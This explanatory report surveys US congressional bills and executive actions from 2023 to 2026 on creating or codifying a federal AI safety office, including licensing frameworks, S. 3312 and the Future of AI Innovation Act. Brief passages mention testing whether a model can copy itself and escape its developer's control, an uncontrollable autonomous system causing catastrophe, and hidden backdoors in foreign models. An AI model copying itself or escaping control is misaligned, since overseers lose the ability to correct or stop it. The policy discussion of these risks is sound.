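# US congressional bills to establish or empower a federal AI safety office, 2023 to 2026

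## The federal AI safety office and what a statute would add

The United States has a small federal office that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous capabilities, but Congress has never passed a law establishing it. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 and 2024 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Commerce Department that does not regulate companies. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

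Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed two kinds of bills on a federal AI safety office. Some would establish in statute the current office, which so far exists only by executive decision, and would keep its dealings with companies voluntary. Others would create or designate a body that could require tests, issue licenses, or block the release of the most capable models. As of early December 2026, none of these bills had become law. The current Congress, the 119th, sits until January 3, 2027.

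### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The office grew out of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order gave NIST 270 days to write voluntary guidelines for building AI safely and for "red-teaming", in which testers try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. It also imposed a legally binding reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Companies had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences, until the Commerce Department set other criteria. The reports had to cover training plans, red-team results, and the protection of the model's weights, which are the numerical parameters that determine its outputs.

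Neither part of the order mentions an AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department announced the institute later that week as its own way of carrying out the order. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists the institute's tasks as helping to develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing environments where researchers could study emerging risks. The Secretary of Commerce kept the power to demand reports.

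The institute therefore had to obtain models by agreement. NIST reached agreements with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the nonpartisan office that does research for Congress, points to two gaps in these arrangements: they did not provide for public transparency about the testing, and they did not include every frontier developer. ("Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose ones, and each bill draws the line differently.)

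President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the compulsory reports ended with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The institute survived, but its future was uncertain. The administration left it out of an international AI summit in Paris that winter. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a new name that kept the word "safety", but the name Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropped it. A few days earlier, Lutnick had described the office as a place where someone could check whether a model was safe and added, "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

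The office's mission changed along with its name. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) kept the voluntary agreements and the testing, but directed the tests toward "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also gave the office the jobs of assessing foreign AI systems, including searching for hidden backdoors, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It omitted authenticating AI-generated content, which had been one of the office's tasks in 2023.

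Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece carried by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation, and found it somewhat contradictory to promise both national security standards and freedom from such standards. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Both have a point, since testing by consent continued almost unchanged, while the list of things to test for became narrower and more focused on foreign rivals. How the change was made matters as much for the bills in Congress as what changed, because a department head could rewrite the mission in a press statement without a vote.

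By October 2026 the office had been renamed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits President Trump's campaign to have AI called "Super Intelligence", or "SI", which Hendrix (2026) discusses in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*. The tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeat the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The name CAISI is still more useful for following the legislation, because most of the 2026 bills came before the second renaming.

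The office's recent work is mostly measurement. It has assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with weights anyone can download. In October the American company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with the office. The questions cover dual-use chemistry, which has both harmless and harmful uses, and the benchmark is partly meant to measure how much a model helps a novice. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The best answered roughly 67 percent of the questions correctly, and models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dual-use.

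### What the office lacks without a statute

First, a statute would give the office protection it now lacks. A president can revoke an executive order, and a secretary can close or redirect an office that exists only by the department's decision. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists both acts of Congress and presidential orders among the sources of the agency's AI work, but only the acts of Congress bind a later administration until Congress changes them.

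Events in 2026 showed how easily the work can move elsewhere. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models before their release. The Congressional Research Service lists the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director, but not NIST, among the bodies responsible for that review and the accompanying classified tests. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there. By November 8, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the staff were reporting to the White House, the center had no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research. But on November 24 the center sought public comment on draft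 guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the help a model gives users beyond what they already know.

A statute could fix the center's location, duties and reporting lines, and an administration would need Congress's agreement to abolish it. A president could still leave a post vacant or set unambitious priorities within the law. A June 2026 text from the House Science Committee (2026) would codify the center but let the Secretary of Commerce study whether to move it out of NIST or make it a separate agency, and what further authority it should have.

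A statute could also authorize funding for an AI safety office. An authorization is a law that creates a program or permits spending on it, while an appropriation provides the money. Congress can appropriate money without an authorization. It allocated $10 million to CAISI within NIST's budget, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), although no statute established the center. But an office without its own authorization has no agreed funding level and must justify its budget from scratch each year. Congress can also appropriate less than it authorized. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized more than $16 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal year 2025, and Congress appropriated about $9 billion. Even if a bill authorizes money for an AI safety office, the appropriations committees still decide how much the office gets.

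CAISI also depends on NIST for staffing. Ordinary federal hiring is slow and pays far less than AI companies do, so agencies that need scarce specialists rely on special hiring powers from Congress. CAISI has no such powers of its own. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035, according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary (2026).

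Finally, the office cannot compel a company to do anything. The Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* lists legal powers that include inviting manufacturers to take part in voluntary product standards and entering into cooperative research agreements. DualChem came out of one of these research agreements. Such agreements can produce good work, but a developer that does not want its model examined can decline to sign one.

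Congress could codify CAISI, giving it a permanent home, a budget line and better hiring rules, and still leave it with no way to make a developer hand over a model. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the heading of the first title begins with "voluntary".

The executive branch has some coercive power of its own. Biden's reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, and in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. But the reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months, and no AI-specific statute specifies when the government may order a suspension or how a company can contest one. Supporters of a regulator and developers who want predictable rules both have reason to be dissatisfied with this.

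### A scale of powers

The bills differ most in how much they would let the government demand. The table lists possible powers roughly from mildest to most intrusive, each with an existing example of a similar power in another field.

| Power | What it would mean for an AI developer | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | The government publishes tests and guidance, and the developer chooses whether to use them. | A vitamin maker may ask the United States Pharmacopeia, a private standards body, to verify its pills, but no law obliges it to. |
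| Compulsory disclosure | The developer must tell the government, or the public, specified facts about its models. | Drug companies must report serious and unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). |
| Compulsory testing | The developer must run specified tests or submit the model to them. | The Environmental Protection Agency can order a chemical manufacturer to test a substance and hand over the results. |
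| Licensing of auditors | Private firms check the developer, and the government decides which firms may do so. | Companies listed on American stock exchanges must use auditors registered with a federally supervised board. |
| Licensing or premarket review of models | The developer needs permission before training or releasing a model, or must wait while officials examine it. | A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. |
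| Orders to stop | The government can make the developer halt training or withdraw a model already in use. | In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. |

A bill can grant these powers in any combination, and a higher power does not always include the lower ones. Congress could, for instance, authorize stop orders without requiring a license. If a license is required, the developer cannot release the model until officials approve it, so a slow or understaffed agency delays the developer. If the agency can only order a stop, the developer can release the model without approval, and a slow agency leaves the public exposed until officials find a reason to intervene.

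Compulsory testing also raises the question of who does it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside firms they select. One answer is to license the auditors, which lets the government set standards of competence and independence without employing enough experts to examine every model itself.

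Federal policy so far has stayed among the milder measures near the top of the table. Biden's order went as far as requiring disclosure. Trump's Executive Order 14409 asks companies to give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it; an earlier outline had suggested 90 days. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order explicitly prohibits licensing or preclearance requirements, while the Congressional Research Service says only that it stops short of them. Under either description, a major developer can stay out of the review. Most of the legislation has been similarly mild. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 survey found that much of what members had proposed since 2023 emphasized voluntary guidelines and reports on companies' own evaluations.

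### How a bill becomes law, or dies

When a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. Bills about NIST usually go to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology or the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. A bill that gives powers to another department may go to another committee or to several. Most bills get no further, because the chair decides which ones the committee takes up. The rest go to a markup, a meeting where committee members amend the bill and vote on it. At a markup on June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

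The bill then needs time on the floor. In the House, the majority's leaders control the schedule, and they often pass uncontroversial bills by a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single senator can block this by objecting. Ending debate then normally takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a contested bill needs support from both parties unless one of them holds 60 seats. Both chambers must pass the same text, which becomes law if the president signs it or if a two-thirds vote in each chamber overrides a veto.

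Sponsors who cannot get floor time often ask congressional leaders and committee chairs to attach their measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress enacts nearly every year, such as the annual defense authorization or the laws that fund the government. This has been the main route for AI legislation. The Congressional Research Service reported that, of the hundreds of bills mentioning artificial intelligence introduced since 2017, fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were AI provisions in appropriations or defense authorization acts. One of them is a direct precedent for codifying CAISI. The General Services Administration, which handles federal buildings and purchasing, launched an AI Center of Excellence on its own initiative in 2019, and Congress wrote the center into law a year later as part of a large spending act.

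Pending bills also lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, even if one chamber has passed them. A sponsor who wants to continue must reintroduce the bill in the next Congress under a new number and start over in committee. The AI bills of 2023 and 2024 lapsed on January 3, 2025, and those of 2025 and 2026 will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress enacts them first.

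## Calls for a licensing body, 2023 to April 2024

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee to consider licensing the most capable AI models, including OpenAI's own. He gave the fullest version of the proposal in reply to Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican who had asked for specific rules (official transcript, Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the license. The agency would also write safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. A model would have to pass the tests before release, and outside experts would audit the results.

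Altman thought licensing would be needed for later systems, as companies approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, but not for the models of 2023. He agreed with Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without an entire licensing scheme.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, also wanted an agency, but one modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a product to 100 million people, a company would have to argue that its benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outside scientists would review the argument. The agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it. Marcus thought the agency should have Cabinet rank, because the risks were too numerous and the technology too fast-moving for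 existing agencies to handle separately.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, opposed a new agency. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, and wanted existing regulators to enforce them so that they could act on current harms without delay. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need, and Montgomery agreed. Under questioning, she also conceded that some AI tools might need a license and that one could imagine a need for a specialized monitoring agency.

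The witnesses disagreed about how to decide which AI systems the government should control. Altman would have decided by what a model can do, Marcus by how many people it reaches, and Montgomery by what it is used for. The following year's proposals differ on the same point.

Senators from both parties supported an agency. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody can build without a license, and wanted a regulator that could put a developer out of business. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress itself could never keep up with the technology. The law firm Pillsbury also listed Democrats Richard Durbin of Illinois and Cory Booker of New Jersey as supporters.

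Other senators had doubts. Kennedy was not sure about an FDA-style review, and Hirono could not picture a licensing scheme for so vast a field. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, expected any agency to fall under the influence of the companies it regulated. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, warned that companies would "run circles" around a new agency unless Congress gave it scientific expertise as well as money.

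### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Less than four months later, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing regime in a one-page outline with no legislative text. They announced it on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*.

The framework, which Senator Blumenthal's office published, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of a general-purpose model. GPT-4 was already on the market, so the framework covered models that Altman would have left unlicensed. It also borrowed from IBM's position by regulating some models according to their use, so a much simpler model could need a license.

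To obtain a license, a developer would have to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance, and adverse incident reporting. The senators did not say how dangerous a model would have to be for the oversight body to refuse a license, or whether the body could order a company to withdraw a model already in use.

The body could audit companies that applied for licenses. It would also run a public database of models and incidents, and report on AI's technical progress and its effects on employment. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules.

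The senators suggested that Congress consider giving state attorneys general the same enforcement authority as this body. People harmed by an AI system could sue the company, even if it held a valid license. This reflected Hawley's preference at the hearing for letting anyone injured by AI sue. Congress would also make clear that AI companies cannot invoke Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

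*Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, endorsed licenses for models like GPT-4 and urged Congress to put them into law. Turning the senators' outline into law would have taken much more drafting. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that the government would first have to define the key elements of what it was licensing. The outline did not define "sophisticated" or "high-risk", and it set no deadline for deciding an application and no scale of fines. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. The two senators' 2025 bill, S. 2938, instead proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy.

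### The April 2024 framework for extreme risks

The next licensing proposal was much narrower. On April 16, 2024, Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island), and Angus King (I-Maine) sent a framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group. Their letter, published by Senator Reed's office (2024), covered only the "extreme risks" that AI would help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber, or nuclear weapons. The senators left fraud, bias, election interference, and job losses to other legislation.

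The senators relied on warnings from government agencies, congressional testimony, and early experiments with language models. They quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who had testified that a small group working in secret could one day use powerful AI to develop a new chemical, biological, or cyber threat. The senators conceded in their letter that a determined person could already find much of the relevant information online, but they worried that one tool might gather it and explain it to people without training. Because this was a forecast about future models, the framework covered only models more advanced than those then available.

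The framework would cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the main threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A model would also have to be either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity, or nuclear development. The senators left out the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so the order could cover a specialized biology model that the framework would not, even though biological weapons were among the framework's four concerns.

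Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would have to check who their customers were, especially foreign ones, and report large purchases or heavy use. A developer would notify the oversight body when it began developing a frontier model and again before starting to train it. During development, it would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft and leaks, and it might have to report on both.

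Licensing was the framework's last step. Before a developer released a model, an evaluation would consider only whether the safeguards against the four risks were sufficient. The license would then set how widely the developer could share the model. A low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers or have limited public use. Developers would have to give notice of training but would not need permission for it, so the government's main power would apply at release. That power would not stop someone from stealing a dangerous model earlier, so the framework relied on cybersecurity standards to address that risk.

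The senators did not choose a home for these powers. They offered four options:

- **An interagency body.** The model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, in which several departments jointly review foreign investments for national security risks. Such a body could draw on specialists in each kind of weapon and keep their departments in contact.
- **The Commerce Department.** It already contained NIST, with its technical staff, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.
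- **The Energy Department.** It had expertise in high-performance computing, oversaw the national laboratories, and was used to handling classified information.
- **A new agency.** The argument for this was that the risks were new and did not fit within any existing agency's jurisdiction.

An existing department could presumably start sooner, but a new agency would not have to balance licensing against an older mission. NIST alone would have been an awkward choice because companies work with it voluntarily, and licensing would give it the power to refuse them permission to sell. Whichever body held the powers, the senators wanted its staff to include AI scientists and engineers, along with weapons and security specialists on loan from other agencies. This partly addressed Blumenthal's warning about expertise, but the framework proposed no budget or special pay.

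Like the Blumenthal–Hawley page, the proposal had no bill text, and MeriTalk's *Senate AI Action Targets Risks, Private Sector Help* described it as a discussion framework. The sponsors invited comments until May 17, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Reed's office. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, replied with *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). MIRI praised the attention to extreme risks but argued that the framework considered only misuse. It said that an autonomous system its developers could not control might cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people, and that the evaluation as written would not test for this. The senators, joined by Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire,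 later turned the framework into S. 5616, the AI Safety Review Office bill of December 2024, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office.

### S. 3312: certification instead of a license

A bipartisan bill introduced between the two frameworks rejected licensing. Senator John Thune (R-SD) filed S. 3312 on November 15, 2023, with Amy Klobuchar (D-MN) and four others. Thune wanted basic rules that would protect consumers and "limit government intervention" (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill from Thune, Capito, Wicker ramps up AI innovation, accountability*).

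Unlike the frameworks, S. 3312 had full legislative text, published in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023). It followed Montgomery's approach of regulating uses. "High-impact" systems were those built to make decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care, or insurance. "Critical-impact" systems were those used in decisions about criminal justice, running critical infrastructure, or collecting biometric data without consent. Systems of both kinds also had to pose a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. The bill set no threshold for computing power, and a general-purpose model did not qualify merely because it was very capable.

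An organization deploying a high-impact system would send the Commerce Department a report on the system's design and safety plans before deployment and every year afterward. For a critical-impact system, the organization would have to assess the risks at least 30 days before making the system public and report to the department within 90 days of completing the assessment, so the report could arrive as late as 60 days after release. Even if the report arrived beforehand, the bill barred the Secretary of Commerce from blocking a release on the basis of it.

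The secretary would issue testing standards for critical-impact systems after consulting an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities, and nonprofit groups. Organizations would certify their own compliance. The department had a year to write a plan for the standards, and each standard would normally take effect at least 180 days after being issued. If the plan took the full year, the first standard would take effect no sooner than about 18 months after the bill became law.

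The penalties in S. 3312 were more substantial. If an organization failed to fix a violation, the secretary could fine it up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved, whichever was greater. The secretary could also forbid an organization to deploy a critical-impact system, but only after an intentional violation. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop violations of the certification rules.

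NIST would have an advisory role, recommending ways for other agencies to oversee high-impact systems in their own fields. Each agency would have 90 days to say whether it would adopt the recommendations, and could refuse if it gave reasons.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, asked the sponsors to cover general-purpose systems and let the secretary block a system that posed an unacceptable risk. It also wanted fines to grow with a company's revenue, and it opposed letting companies correct a violation before paying a penalty. The bill had little bearing on the weapons risks in the April 2024 framework without the first two changes, which would have brought it close to premarket review. Because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, a rule tied to intended uses may miss what a general-purpose model makes possible, a problem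 Hirono had raised at the hearing.

The bill got further than either framework. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it with a substitute text on July 31, 2024, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*. The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), reached the Senate calendar on December 18. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later. The provisions described here are from the bill as introduced.

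Two proposed commissions would have had different powers from all of these. At the hearing, Welch promised that he and Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado would reintroduce a bill to create a digital platform commission. It would have been a permanent regulator with power to write binding rules, but it would have regulated companies as platforms, including social media, rather than regulating AI models by their capability. A House bill proposed a national AI commission that could recommend how to regulate AI but would have had no power over companies.

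### The case against licensing, and the replies

Even supporters of licensing worried that it would keep new companies out. Altman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI could handle the burden of regulation but smaller companies might not. Marcus feared that Congress might appear to act while doing little more than excluding small competitors. The usual proposed solution was to license only the largest models. Altman wanted lighter rules for startups and independent researchers, and the April 2024 framework used its 10<sup>26</sup> threshold for the same purpose.

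That reply works well for a company building a modest model, but it is weaker for one trying to catch up with the leaders, which would need a license just as it became a serious competitor. Altman's testimony suggests that licensing might add only a small obstacle, since the cost of training already kept the number of frontier companies low. But the Blumenthal–Hawley framework had no numerical threshold, and its license for high-risk uses could have applied to small firms in fields such as facial recognition.

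Hawley objected that agencies usually end up serving the industries they regulate. He called this the history of the past hundred years and asked why Congress should not simply let injured people sue. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take a decade, that existing law leaves gaps, and that courts are poorly suited to harms such as mass-produced misinformation. Lawsuits also generally follow an injury, which is little help if the injury is a biological attack. The September framework combined the two approaches, with conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff and private lawsuits in case the agency failed to act. Such rules can stop an official from holding shares in a regulated company, but they do not give the agency its own experts. An agency that has to learn from the companies what a dangerous model looks like may come to see the risks as they do.

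The proposal drew more suspicion because it came from the industry. Durbin could not recall large companies coming before Congress to plead for regulation. Altman's position later changed. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 he was telling senators that regulation must not "slow us down". The change shows that Congress could not rely on the industry's support to last, but it does not show that the 2023 proposal was an attempt to shut out competitors. If anything, a company counting on licenses to protect it would have had reason to keep asking for them.

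Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would be harder for a licensing agency to control. The agency could order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, and the developer could not monitor how they used them. A strict license might therefore end open release, which many researchers and small companies depend on. Altman did not want to slow open-source work, but warned that a smaller model could still do great harm. Marcus cited Auto-GPT, open-source software that let an AI system use the internet and source code, and argued that an outside agency should check such a product for cybersecurity risks before release.

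The tiered licenses of April 2024 were the most developed reply, because they would allow open release of low-risk models and restrict only the rest. But they depended heavily on the first evaluation, since withdrawing the license would achieve little if the evaluators had missed a danger in an open-weight model. An American license also could not bind a foreign developer. Durbin raised this problem at the hearing, and Altman said one danger of an agency was that it could slow American companies while China advanced. He answered that the United States could use its influence over the supply of advanced chips to press for common standards. The April framework's checks on foreign customers for computing hardware relied on the same influence.

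Critics could say it was too early to know where to set the threshold for requiring a license. Altman called computing power the easiest threshold but not necessarily the best one, since more efficient methods would let developers build equally capable models with less of it. He preferred a threshold based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. That would be more accurate but harder to apply in advance, because developers can estimate computing power before training but can only test for dangerous abilities once they have a model. The April 2024 framework used computing power and called for regular review of the figure.

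Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that if the government waited for concrete harms, regulation would almost certainly come too late, because AI advances and spreads faster than policymakers act (quoted in Roll Call, *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, 2024). This is a good reason to build the agency and its tests early, but it does not show where to set the threshold. If Congress writes a poor threshold into statute, correcting it could take another act of Congress unless the agency has the power to change it.

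## The 2024 bills to write the AI Safety Institute into law

On April 18, 2024, two days after the letter proposing licenses for extreme risks, another bipartisan group of senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which would have put the AI Safety Institute into law without giving it power over companies. The sponsors were Senate Commerce Committee chair Maria Cantwell (D-Washington), Todd Young (R-Indiana), John Hickenlooper (D-Colorado), and Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee). Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog, described the bill as about innovation, not regulation. A House bill with the same central purpose followed in September. Committees approved both bills by voice vote, but neither received a floor vote.

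### S. 4178 as introduced

The original text of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* gave the Commerce Department a year to establish the institute. The Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who heads NIST, would appoint the institute's director. The institute would promote voluntary technical standards, advise federal agencies that wanted to use AI, and help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI systems.

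The institute would research how to measure a model's safety, security, and capabilities. It would work with the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation, and private organizations to perform "regular benchmarking and capability evaluations", including red-teaming when the director thought it appropriate. It would study how foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, behave after retraining. It would also give agencies tools for tracking incidents in which AI caused harm, share data on incidents and vulnerabilities with allies, and write guidelines on AI-generated content, privacy, and the documentation of models and training data.

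The institute would evaluate AI's effects using only public information and information that companies volunteered. The bill stated that it gave the director of NIST no new enforcement authority. A developer could refuse a test, or release a model after a bad result, without penalty under the bill.

The bill's other large program was a set of testbeds, meaning facilities for rigorous and repeatable tests. NIST would run them with the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department, whose national laboratories have powerful computers and can handle classified work. The testbeds would give priority to security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear threats and AI that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. The April 2024 licensing framework covered largely the same dangers, but under this bill developers would volunteer their models. A related program would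 test foundation models for accuracy, bias, and unexpected behavior, and could publish the findings for a general audience. Separate testbeds would use AI to discover new materials, which was one of Blackburn's reasons for supporting the bill. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*, she pointed to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in her home state.

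Much of the rest concerned research and competitiveness. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would choose 20 government datasets to create or improve for training and evaluating AI, and agencies would award grants for the work if Congress provided the money. Agencies would also announce at least three prize competitions or similar investments, on subjects that could include chip design and detecting fentanyl at the border. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on regulations that impede AI innovation. The administration would seek a coalition of like-minded governments to align AI standards and, where appropriate, share safety information.

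The bill authorized no specific sum for the institute. It raised the number of technical experts NIST could hire outside the normal process from 15 to 30 and extended that power to the end of 2035. The institute's director could accept gifts from public and private donors, but not from foreign governments.

### The version the committee approved

The Senate Commerce Committee replaced the bill's whole text at its markup on July 31, 2024. The new version gave NIST 90 days to establish the institute instead of a year, but narrowed the institute's mission to helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. It dropped the duties to research how to measure model safety, perform regular capability evaluations, and develop tools for tracking incidents, along with the guidelines on privacy and documentation.

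The institute could still assess AI systems, and the new list of functions was not exhaustive, so it could continue the omitted work. But a future administration could drop that work without breaking the law, and a statute was supposed to prevent that kind of change. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) criticized the wording of the remaining duties, which had the AI Safety Institute "supporting" red-teaming and "coordinating" on testbeds. The group wanted the AI Safety Institute to be able to test models itself, because it could bring resources and expertise that companies were unlikely to have in-house.

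The new text no longer provided for a director of the institute, although a later clause still referred to one. It also dropped the power to accept gifts.

Companies gained stronger protection for information they shared with the institute. Anything a company considered confidential would be exempt from public records requests, and only the company and the institute could see it. The institute could give other agencies or the public aggregated information with identifying details removed. The Future of Life Institute accepted the exemption from public disclosure because companies would share information voluntarily, but it wanted a national security exception to the limit on who could see the information. Without one, the institute might find a dangerous capability in a model and be unable to show the Defense Department the confidential evidence.

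The committee kept the testbeds but added conditions. The deadline for starting them moved from 180 days to a year, and the program would end after seven years. Developers could volunteer AI agents and robots as well as models, but the committee removed the references to testing for bias and publishing reports. NIST would have to reimburse the Energy Department for using the national laboratories' computers or staff, unless the requirement was waived. The bill still authorized no money for the testbeds, so NIST would presumably have had to pay for them from an already tight budget. The committee also made the prize competitions optional and replaced the required data grants with permission to set up partnerships.

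The Senate Commerce Committee promised "rigorous testing for advanced AI models" in its announcement of the vote, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*. Under the approved text, most of that testing would have happened in the testbeds rather than at the institute.

### The amendments by Cruz, Budd, and Young

Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, proposed an amendment to replace the bill with a ten-year moratorium on President Biden's AI order, the White House's earlier AI Bill of Rights, or anything similar. No other senator supported it, according to Axios (2024). MeriTalk reported that other attempts to weaken the order also failed.

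Cruz nevertheless won a broad restriction on federal AI policy. Within seven days of the bill becoming law, the president would have had to prohibit agencies from requiring or encouraging any of 13 ideas. MeriTalk mentioned two of them, that one race or sex is inherently superior and that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Several others concerned the design and testing of AI. Agencies could not have recommended that developers design systems to prevent disparate impacts or assess such impacts before release. Disparate impacts are worse outcomes for a protected group, intended or not. The prohibition would have covered NIST, so an office meant to promote better AI testing could not have recommended disparate impact assessments, an established kind of test.

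Critics told IT Brew (2024) that the amendment was meant to undo protections in Biden's order. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, also said it was aimed at AI ethics provisions.

A second successful Cruz amendment would require outside fellows, consultants, and contractors to certify that they would not perform inherently governmental functions. Inspectors general would audit their work every year, including who paid them. The Future of Life Institute warned that this could discourage experts from helping with complex programs such as the testbeds. But the audits would address possible conflicts of interest, since a fellow paid from outside the government may advise on matters that affect the funder.

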